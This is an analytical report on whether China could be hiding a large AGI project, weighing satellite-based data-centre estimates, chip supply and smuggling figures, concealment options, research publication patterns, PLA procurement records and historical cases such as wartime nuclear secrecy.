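Chips aren't visible in satellite images, so Cottier and Bye inferred which chips each building held from the date it opened. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older Ascend 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Including the 910Bs, the total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

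SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, had about 14 times Horinger's capacity by an earlier estimate. Weeks later, on 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 18 times Horinger's capacity.

### Where the errors come in

The top of the interval is nearly four times the bottom, and some of that uncertainty comes from the cooling units. Epoch applied the same method to the first Colossus site, in Memphis, and got estimates from 200 to 500 MW for a facility with a published capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. If the Horinger estimate were wrong by the same proportions, the true limit could be between about 170 and 430 MW.

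The 76 per cent occupancy figure also covers the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone with other data centres, and Huawei may fill its own racks faster or slower than its neighbours. Moving fans show that a building is in use, but not that it is full.

The choice of chip matters even more. If Huawei had sent its newest chips elsewhere and filled Horinger with 910Bs, the total would be much lower. Smuggled Nvidia chips would make it higher, since they do more computing for the same electricity. As a plausibility check, Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger would have used about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs sold. This check could not have revealed an error in the sales estimates, because they had used the same estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

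H100-equivalents are also a crude unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Training a large model also depends on memory, software and the links between chips, where Huawei has had trouble. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The figure of 81,000 therefore probably overstates Horinger's capacity for training.

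Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If all three are about the same size, together they have a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity. If China were openly gathering its chips for an AI sprint, it would have built a larger site by now.

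The pictures can't show who uses the chips, though Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of customer.

### The chips China has

The number of chips produced limits the size of a secret project. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910Cs, equivalent to 690,000 H100s, or 0.76 H100s per chip. A hidden copy of Horinger, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 107,000 910Cs, roughly 12 per cent of those sold. A hidden rival to Colossus 2 would need about 1.5 million at the size Cottier and Bye gave for that site, or 1.9 million at its updated size. The larger figure is more than twice Huawei's total sales of the chip.

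These sales figures are estimates, but they are close to another group's estimate of production. Epoch estimates that 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs had been sold by March 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, or 1.3 million over the two years. The two groups may have used some of the same industry sources, so their agreement supports the figures but doesn't confirm them.

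If the state took that 12 per cent, or 107,000 chips, Huawei's other customers would have to wait longer. Supply is already short. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling its AI systems abroad because it could not satisfy buyers at home. But Huawei doesn't publish a list of its customers, and a telecom operator could place the order over a year without attracting attention. The chip records therefore can't rule out a second Horinger.

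### Loosening the ceiling

Huawei's 910C is only one of the chips that Chinese developers use, so a ceiling based on it alone is too low.

| Source of computing | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Ascend 910Bs sold by March 2026 | 190,000 |
| All Huawei chips made in 2026 | 750,000 |
| Nvidia H200s imported under licence | 40,000 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 1.1 million |
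| Chips rented abroad | 1 million |

The 910B row is based on 600,000 chips, each assumed to be worth about a third of an H100. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, and rates the new Ascend 950 at half an H100, which is less than the 910C. The 2026 row overlaps with the first two because Huawei made some of these chips before the end of March. Allowing for the overlap, the 910Bs, 910Cs and newer chips that Huawei will have made by the end of 2026 come to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 alone has.

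Legal imports make little difference. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025.

Smuggling adds far more. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW). An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 1.5 GW would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so any among the total would raise its equivalent in H100s.

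Smuggled AI servers can show up in customs records. When a server made in Taiwan reaches China by way of Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese goods. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Many of these are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the machines that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000–450,000 each, and only AI servers are that expensive. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a similar mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

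A single smuggling network can move enough chips to fill a site the size of Horinger. Grunewald cites a report that one broker helped move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, for at least $7.5 billion. If each chip matched one H100 in computing power, that is three times Horinger's capacity. In another case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 MW of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, which was a good reason to suspect that the servers had gone elsewhere.

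For a secret project, smuggled chips have an advantage over Huawei's because their buyers and sellers already hide them. Most known buyers are companies, though. According to financing documents that Grunewald describes, a firm owned by an internet alcohol retailer sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and Moonshot now rents them from that company. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, an ordinary firm can disguise its supply well, and a ministry could presumably do at least as well.

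Rented chips are the least suitable for secret work. They are in other countries, and their owners may keep records of who used them and can switch them off. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have also needed an American licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, says the rule closes a loophole. The rule also extends licence requirements for the chips themselves to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. A front company might still get access, but a government would be unwise to depend on one for its most secret programme.

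The highest recent estimate of the total comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, gives the institute's figure as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, including about 1 million in foreign clouds. This exceeds the sum of the table's rows because the institute also counted other Chinese chips and other legal imports. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing. Subtracting the 1 million in foreign clouds from almost half of 4.6 million would leave nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, close to the table's figure.

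About 3.6 million H100-equivalents are inside China. A copy of Horinger would use 2 per cent of them, and a rival to Colossus 2 would use 41 per cent. The 910C alone could not supply a Chinese Colossus 2, but all the sources together could. The state would have to take that computing from companies that badly need it. Their models would probably fall behind as a result, but so far they have kept up.

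The ceiling will rise. The institute expects China to have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, although 2.8 million of those would be in foreign clouds and the forecast predates the new American rule. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need limits Huawei's output, but Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030. In a deliberately generous scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027. At half an H100 each, that year's output would be enough for one Colossus 2. American companies will have built larger sites by then, and in the same scenario Huawei would still produce only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

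Estimates of China's total chips and their known uses are far too rough to reveal a secret project by subtracting one from the other. A ChinaTalk study of demand put the use of AI services by Chinese businesses at about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 21 per cent of all the computing used to answer users. That implies a total of about 240,000 for answering users, against 3.6 million in the country. Training, idle chips and inefficient software account for some of the difference, and either estimate could be badly wrong. The remainder is large enough that it could include several secret projects, but there may be none.

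### What satellites miss

Satellite images are useful for checking claims about a known place. In April 2025 the operator of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with a satellite image from the same month and found that the foundations were still unfinished.

Searching for an unknown site is much harder, and the Federation doesn't think satellite images are well suited to it. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so imaging the whole country once would cost around $144 million at the lowest price. Free images are generally either less detailed or older. Each pixel in the Copernicus images is ten metres across, which is enough to show that somebody has cleared a field but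 not to count cooling fans. Google Earth's images are sharp enough to show fans, but they come mostly from archives, so a new site may not be in them yet. Outside researchers therefore concentrate on places that officials or companies have already mentioned.

Analysts also have limited time to spot a data centre, because construction changes the landscape in obvious ways but a finished site shows little activity beyond a few cars outside. At Horinger, each building took about two years to go from a shell to full operation. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under 12 months. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of Horinger in all, and with so few images of a site nobody had mentioned, analysts could easily miss its construction.

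*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of new data centres as highly feasible, but warns that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds and may not even distinguish them from factories. Cooling equipment is the best clue. Infrared images can also help, because a data centre that runs day and night stays at a nearly constant temperature.

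#### Building underground

Tunnels would hide the buildings and perhaps much of the cooling equipment, which would defeat the method that worked at Horinger. But a hall that uses 170 MW would still have to release nearly 170 MW of heat through vents, cooling towers or warm water. Digging also produces a great deal of rock and soil, which has to be put somewhere. Intelligence agencies have instruments for detecting underground construction, but private analysts generally don't. An underground site could therefore be hidden from open observers and still be well known to the American government.

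#### Hiding the electricity

Hundreds of thousands of chips use about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts, and the power lines that supply them are visible even in public satellite images. According to the proposal, this would help inspectors, who could visit any place that used an abnormal amount of power.

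A state could hide a data centre at an aluminium smelter, which already needs a large, steady supply of electricity. The chips could go in a disused part of the plant. To avoid suspicion, the plant would have to keep taking in raw material and shipping aluminium in believable quantities, and the state would need an explanation for the new cooling towers. Without inspectors, outsiders would probably not notice a 170 MW data centre at a large smelter, but one drawing several gigawatts would use more power than even a very large smelter plausibly could.

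#### Spreading the chips out

Spreading chips across many small sites would cost less than hiding them underground. Huawei plans to sell its newer chips in tightly linked groups of 8,192. At about 1.5 kW per chip, as at Horinger, each group would need about 12 MW. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50–100 MW because smaller ones may be in existing city buildings and have no recognisable features. Fourteen such groups at separate sites would have about as many chips as Horinger, and none would stand out in satellite images.

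Spreading a project across distant sites slows training, because chips that work on the same model have to exchange results constantly, and the exchange takes longer between cities than within a building. Developers can reduce this traffic by having each group of chips work alone for longer before it shares its results, but nobody has publicly trained a leading model across a dozen distant sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that if training worked well across thousands of consumer devices, any scheme based on tracking AI chips would fail. A dispersed project that used ordinary AI chips would still be subject to the chip ceiling.

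The simplest way to hide a large AI project would be to put it in existing data centres. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 in China, with over 24 GW of capacity and many vacant racks. State telecom operators own about a third of that capacity, or 8 GW. A secret project the size of Horinger (170 MW) would take up 2 per cent of the operators' space and require no new building that satellites could photograph. Published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15, so they are too uncertain to reveal a project of that size.

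#### Detection without inspectors

Most of the verification proposals depend on access that outsiders don't have in China. They call for sales records from chipmakers, cameras inside data centres, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspectors. Even the analysis of the Memphis site used figures from the local utility and photographs from a chartered plane, which showed 35 gas turbines where the company had permission for 15. Outsiders won't be able to take such photographs over a Chinese army base. Chinese local governments do publish useful notices, such as the one announcing that Building 2 at Horinger was complete, but they wouldn't publish one for a secret site.

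### How size changes the odds

Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so we can estimate how much power projects of other sizes would need if they relied on Huawei's chips.

| Project | H100-equivalents | Ascend 910Cs | Share of computing inside China | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model for the army | 1,000 | 1,300 | 0.03% | 2 MW |
| Medium-sized laboratory | 10,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% | 21 MW |
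| Copy of Horinger | 81,000 | 107,000 | 2% | 170 MW |
| Rival to Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.9 million | 41% | 3,100 MW |

The first two would be invisible. China's data centres average around 24 MW of capacity, so the medium-sized laboratory would fit inside one ordinary facility. A copy of Horinger is large enough to see, but an analyst who found it would probably list it as one more commercial data centre.

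By contrast, the project in the last row would need 3.1 GW, about 13 per cent of all the data-centre capacity Everlyn and colleagues found in China. Nvidia's newest chips might cut that to around 1 GW, but China would have to smuggle in about 590,000 of them. Either way, the builders would leave traces in power lines, trade statistics and Huawei's waiting list. They might disguise some of these traces, but probably not all of them for years. The absence of such traces is fairly strong evidence that no secret Chinese project of this size exists.

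The lack of evidence from satellites and chip records is weaker evidence that no serious attempt at AGI exists. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. A hidden laboratory with as many chips as Horinger could start from the same open-weight models as everyone else and might get almost as far as the companies have. To overtake the Americans with so little computing power, it would need a better method, which satellite images would not reveal.

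### Beijing Military City

The most specific public suggestion of a hidden AGI site concerns a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. The *Financial Times* reported on it in early 2025, using satellite pictures and American intelligence sources. According to NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon*, which relays the report, construction began in mid-2024 on a 1,500-acre site, and images showed deep holes. A former American intelligence official expected a secure command centre with partly buried bunkers to replace one from the Cold War (Construction Briefing, 2025). Renny Babiarz, a former government imagery analyst, said the pictures suggest "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways" (Newsmax, *US Intel*, 2025).

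In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster argues that the complex could also contain a giant data centre. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and was writing in a personal capacity. His main reason is that a command centre would be excellent cover, since nobody would wonder about the guards and fences. The site is also very large and has room to grow, possibly over a neighbouring golf course. Nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He adds that AGI developers would want one huge campus, because training slows when the chips are far apart.

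He acknowledges that the case is weak. He found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities at this time", and describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that a government with a covert AGI programme would conceal the evidence. That is true and might explain why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't make the programme more likely to exist.

Most of Webster's reasons are weak evidence of a data centre under the site. An army building only a command centre would still want guards, tunnels and plenty of land, so these features are about equally likely either way. His size comparison is also misleading. He compares the site's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but 92 acres (about 4 million square feet) is the floor area Meta announced for its buildings. The land around them is many times larger.

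The argument for a single campus also counts against him. One huge site is better for training, but it is also the easiest arrangement to detect, because all the electricity has to arrive in one place. Newspapers have reported on this site since 2025, and American intelligence is plainly interested in it. A state that wanted to hide a data centre could choose a less closely watched place or borrow space from China Telecom. The chip ceiling also applies here, because building tunnels doesn't increase the supply of chips.

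The lake would help less than it seems. For example, a lake of one square kilometre with an average depth of five metres would warm by one degree every six hours if it absorbed a gigawatt of heat and lost none. A real lake would lose heat to the air but stay warm enough for infrared satellites to detect, and in a Beijing winter it might stay unfrozen while all the other lakes nearby froze.

Electricity supply offers the clearest test. A command centre might need tens of megawatts, while a rival to Colossus 2 would need at least about a gigawatt. Analysts can roughly estimate a substation's capacity from its size. In Memphis, they correctly inferred that one substation supplied about 150 MW because it was as large as another whose capacity the utility had published. Several very large substations at Beijing Military City, with new high-voltage lines leading to them, would be strong evidence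 for Webster's idea. Long rows of backup generators or a lake that stayed warm all winter would be further evidence.

A finished complex with one modest substation and a frozen lake would nearly rule out a giant data centre, but not a small one. Any modern command centre needs servers, and the Chinese army would probably want to run AI on some of them, so a photograph of Huawei racks being unloaded at the gate would be weak evidence of a large AI project unless there were tens of thousands of racks.

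## What do researchers, papers and military contracts show?

A secret AI project would need people as well as chips, and people leave records. Scientists list their employers on their papers, institutes advertise jobs, and the Chinese army posts many of its purchases online so that companies can bid. Ordinary research and government work leave the same kinds of records, so analysts have to work out which ones point to an attempt at AGI.

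### Counting papers on general AI

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) is the most detailed search of the scientific literature. Many Chinese scientists had said they were working towards AGI, and the study examines whether their papers support this. It concentrates on 2018 to 2022, the years after the State Council published its AI plan.

The researchers began by listing a dozen topics on which progress might lead to AGI, including memory, reasoning, machine vision, robotics and brain-like chips. They turned these into Chinese and English search terms, ran them through several large databases of papers, and discarded irrelevant results. Each remaining paper earned two points if an expert considered it significant, and one point each for a leading journal, a national funder, many citations and many downloads. To find work that the search terms had missed, the researchers looked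 up other work by anyone who had written a paper with at least three points, which added about 130 papers. Further searches by scientist, funding code and conference brought the collection to 850 papers.

The papers had more than 2,000 authors and covered all twelve topics. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

The collection shows that many Chinese scientists work on hard problems in AI, but it is weak evidence of what the state wants. The topics are so broad that any country with a large AI community would publish on all of them, and there is no American or British collection to compare it with. The researchers also left out thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones and face recognition because the technology was routine, so the collection can't be used to estimate the share of Chinese AI research aimed at AGI. Only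 61 of the 850 papers discussed AGI as a goal without addressing any of the twelve topics.

CSET's definition of the goal has also changed. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) looked for any broadly capable AI that could work by itself in new situations, and rejected the usual association with human-level intelligence. In 2025 three of the same researchers defined AGI as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skills in most cognitive operations, and cited the 850-paper study for examples of Chinese institutions pursuing it. A paper on how robots learn to navigate fits the first definition, but it doesn't show that its author is trying to build AI that fits the second.

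The study is more useful for showing who does this research and where. Most of it happens in Beijing, though the share is probably lower than the 70 per cent CSET calculated for five closely linked institutions there. CSET added up 153 papers from Peking University, 152 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), 139 from Tsinghua University, 104 from the Academy's own university and 39 from BIGAI. The total of 587 counts a paper twice if it has authors from two of the five. Such papers are probably common, since CASIA's director is also a dean at the Academy's university.

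### Wuhan and the other routes to AGI

Two groups of these Beijing researchers are trying out their ideas in Wuhan, an industrial city in central China. According to CSET's May 2025 study of the city, CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" in May 2021 that would bring AI into Wuhan's factories, laboratories and businesses. In November 2022, a second group set up an institute there under Peking University, with BIGAI's director, Song-Chun Zhu, as chief scientist. The institute's main project is a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could test policies before applying them to real people.

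Zhu believes that AGI needs embodiment, meaning that a system learns by acting in the physical world or a close simulation of it, not just from a fixed store of text. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". The designers also give the system values, which motivate it to explore and are supposed to keep its behaviour acceptable to the Party. In Wuhan, the developers hope that AI will help run the city, learn from the results, and become capable enough to take on more of the work.

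There are good reasons to think this is a sincere attempt to reach AGI by another path. Zhu's institute opened two years before ChatGPT, so he wasn't following a trend. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) already described a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human cognition. In 2022 BIGAI began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI, and the country's main science foundation used its 2025 funding guide to request research on simulated societies and humanlike learning. State funding for such unproven methods fits a frontrunner better than a follower.

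William Hannas, who led the CSET studies, told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 per cent of Chinese government spending on AGI might go to alternatives to large language models. But he based this on the number of funding items in official documents, and acknowledged that nobody knew the exact amounts. If the state made four small grants for brain research and six enormous ones for language models, this method would still put the share for alternatives at 40 per cent.

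The computing power in Wuhan suggests a modest effort. The centre that hosts CASIA's main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, as is usual for such centres, it equals about 400 H100s, or roughly a two-hundredth of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Wuhan's computing centres together were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s on the same assumption, but they also serve gene sequencing, defence research and hundreds of companies. Zhu could reply that his approach needs less data and may need fewer chips. He may be right, but a simulator would need a great deal of computing if each of its millions of inhabitants were to think like a person.

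The work in Wuhan is also useful to officials who don't care about AGI. Zhu has said the simulator could help manage megacities and monitor how their populations move, which Chinese authorities would want in any case. By September 2024 the CASIA platform's computing centre was serving 300 companies, so a mayor could defend it as ordinary industrial policy.

Most plausibly, the scientists want AGI, the central government funds them as a cheap hedge in case language models fail, and Wuhan wants industry. The effort would look more like a national bid to lead if the government gave these institutes as many chips as the leading companies have, or extended the simulator to other cities before it had proved useful in Wuhan. CSET expects the simulator to spread only if it succeeds or shows promise.

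### Following the researchers

Analysts can also use papers to trace researchers' careers. Wang Feiyue, one of the ten most prolific authors in CSET's collection, has held posts at CASIA and the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. These posts connect research on general AI with the armed forces, but they don't show what Wang does for them. Affiliations also show where skills came from. Authors in the collection listed the University of California, Los Angeles, 28 times, far more than any other foreign institution, because Zhu had run a research centre there for 18 years.

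Job advertisements help establish when projects began. CSET noticed that BIGAI was still hiring its first staff in early 2021, a few months before CASIA announced its platform in Wuhan, and inferred that CASIA's project had probably begun separately.

A hidden attempt at AGI with present methods would probably need a few hundred people, including many who had already trained large models. Few of these experienced people work at universities. Much of China's AI elite has emerged since ChatGPT, mostly at technology giants and start-ups, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The state would therefore have to take engineers from companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek, or leave them in their jobs and use their work.

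If a secret project recruited researchers, they might stop publishing. In 1942 a Soviet physicist guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from their journals. CSET's collection could be a baseline for a similar test. It lists about 1,760 Chinese authors, and 245 of them wrote at least two of the papers, including 32 who wrote at least five. If a project recruited 200 people from the whole list, their absence would be hard to notice because most of the authors appear only once, but the loss of 200 of the 245 repeat authors would be obvious.

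A smaller project could go unnoticed, since researchers stop publishing for many reasons, such as becoming managers, founding companies, or working for employers who protect commercial secrets. Suppose a tenth of the 245, or about 25 people, stop each year. If a secret project took another 20, the total would rise to 45, and an analyst could easily attribute the increase to a boom in start-ups. It would be more suspicious if those 20 had all worked on the same problem and stopped publishing within a few months of each other.

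Researchers are harder to track by name in English-language publications. Chinese characters identify a person fairly well, but many different names look the same in the Latin alphabet, and some English-language journals print only a surname and initials. CSET could not match 30 per cent of first authors in English-language publications to their Chinese names, so an analyst might lose track of someone who was still publishing.

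Leading Chinese developers show no sign of having stopped publishing as a group. DeepSeek released a new tool for compressing text into images in October 2025, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. These releases are good evidence against a mass transfer of engineers into secret work, but they reveal little about individuals. CSET's collection ends in early 2023, so it can't show who has stopped publishing since.

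#### Travel limits

The following reports of travel limits on AI staff all depend on Bloomberg's sources, so they do not independently confirm one another. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that some staff at private companies now needed official approval to go abroad. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) repeated the story, which Reuters could not immediately verify. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* noted that the sources had not specified how widely the limits applied or to which jobs. Bloomberg also reported in September that some executives' families needed approval.

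The reports are probably right in outline. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were advising AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, so requiring formal approval would be a natural next step. The officially published exit rules that took effect in September 2026 also allow the authorities to stop people who break the rules on exporting technology from leaving. However, the exit rules are vague. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies them only from actual cases, as The New Indian Express reports.

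China had already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state companies, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*). Extending the restrictions to private AI companies shows that officials consider the companies' engineers a strategic asset, but it does not show that officials have given them a secret task.

The travel limits also make it harder to detect a hidden project. If a well-known researcher stopped attending foreign conferences, that used to be a slight clue that something had changed. Now the researcher may just have been refused permission to travel.

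### What the army buys

The PLA runs an online procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Some are requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants. Others are award notices, which name the winner and usually give the price.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), an early attempt to use such records, examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Two later studies used much larger samples from 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 award notices, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analysed more than 9,000 requests.

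To find the award notices, the researchers searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network", "swarm" and "unmanned". They then compared each result's title with longer lists of keywords and asked an OpenAI language model whether the purchase fitted their definition of AI. If the two checks disagreed, a person decided. The researchers used much the same method for the requests.

Their definition includes anything that "may involve" AI, so the samples contain virtual-reality equipment, smart manufacturing and data collection, and probably overstate how much AI the army buys. But a broad search helps when looking for an AGI project. The keywords included "strong AI" and the ordinary Chinese words for artificial intelligence, which form part of the Chinese term for AGI, so the search would have found any public notice that mentioned AGI.

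Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 award notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts more closely:

| Type of supplier | Total of known prices | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state owner | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
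| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Companies that report no state owner won the most contracts, 764, but some may have state owners they don't disclose. The army published 1,039 AI awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is an increase of 20 per cent, although the study gives it as 16.

The total of $535.5 million is far too small to pay for a frontrunner's computing. Smuggled Nvidia chips have cost about $31,000 each, so the whole sum would have bought about 17,000 chips, roughly a fifth of Horinger's capacity, and left nothing for drones or software.

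The army spent the money on much narrower projects. The contracts include drone simulators, a speech-translation system from the company iFlytek Digital, and a $5.1 million system for combining large datasets. Units requested software to detect submarines, predict the orbits of satellites, generate fake videos and monitor people's phones. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many projects had to be finished in three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues think many were trials or prototypes.

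Neither study's main findings include anything like the training of a frontier model. Such a project would need thousands of chips linked together for months and a permanent team of specialists, so a series of six-month contracts would be a poor way to organise it. Some units did ask for Nvidia or AMD chips, which Probasco and colleagues plan to examine in later work. A request for tens of thousands of these chips, rather than a few racks, would change this assessment.

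CASIA, the institute that wrote 152 of the papers on general AI, also won five military contracts. One was for algorithms to process audio, and another was for recognising magnetic anomalies, a method navies use to find submarines. An institute can thus pursue AGI and work for the military, but in these two contracts the military was buying CASIA's skill at analysing signals.

### DeepSeek in the army

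The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, posted over about six months in 2025. At 25,000 notices a day, the platform would have posted about 4.5 million in that time, so these were roughly one in 100,000. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers built around Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work.

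DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a contractor can adapt the models without asking the company. The contracts are therefore evidence that the army finds the models useful, but not that DeepSeek works for the army.

Military researchers have proposed using the models to plan operations, guide drones and interpret radar signals. Some engineers already use them, including a team at an aircraft design institute in Shenyang. Other military experts have doubts. Researchers at the army's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too big for small drones. The more compact V3 suits such drones better, but it reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Much of the enthusiasm comes from papers about what the models could do, and some of those papers rely on tests with very small samples.

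The PLA's interest in DeepSeek is slight evidence that China has no better secret model. If the PLA had one, it would have less reason to pay contractors to adapt a public model. But the leaders of a secret project would probably not share their model with ordinary units, which would keep buying whatever was available.

### Secret and withdrawn tenders

Both CSET studies use only public notices, which the army publishes to attract companies that have never worked with it. Advertising suits small experiments with commercial technology, and the army can later invite companies that win these contracts to do further work privately. The larger and more sensitive a project is, the less likely the army is to advertise it, so the public sample probably makes military AI look smaller and more experimental than it is.

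The lack of a tender for frontier training is good evidence only against a project that the army was willing to advertise. If a secret AGI project had a 5 per cent chance of leaving a recognisable public notice, through carelessness or a contractor's mistake, finding none would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 and would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the project exists.

The public record has gaps as well. McFaul and colleagues lacked a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, and more than a quarter of their notices gave no price. Prices were most often missing for universities and research institutes, the suppliers most likely to do original research.

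The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. The army may have removed them because foreigners were reading them, or they may have expired. The researchers quote from some of the requests but don't identify the documents, partly because the material is sensitive. They invite readers with questions to contact them. They translated the requests with a language model and checked only a subset of the translations. Anyone who wants to check the other translations, or compare the army's future requests with those of 2023 and 2024, will need access to CSET's copies.

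## How accurate were past estimates of secret state programmes?

Historians now know the truth about some secret programmes and what outsiders believed about them at the time. Comparing the two lets researchers test how reliably people can infer whether a secret project exists from missing papers, supply limits and suspicious buildings. People now use the same kinds of evidence to judge whether China has a hidden AI project.

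### Missing papers and a rising share price

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred an American bomb project from papers missing from American journals. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet Union suspended its nuclear research and Flyorov trained as a bomber engineer. In April 1942, after noticing the gap in the journals, he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, according to a 1995 book review in The New York Review of Books.

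He was right, but the silence had begun before there was much of a project. Physics Today (1976) describes how physicists in the United States censored themselves. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, tried to persuade laboratories in several countries to withhold results on fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible, but a French team refused. In June 1940 two researchers at Berkeley published an essential step towards making plutonium. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send him papers on fission for approval. Within weeks the sensitive papers had stopped appearing. The government took no part in this, and President Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser to go ahead with exploring a bomb until October 1941.

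If Flyorov had already concluded in the autumn of 1940 that the missing papers meant a state was building a bomb, he would have been about a year too early. Physicists had stopped publishing because they feared a bomb was possible. Chinese AI researchers might likewise stop publishing because of their own worries, rather than because of a state project.

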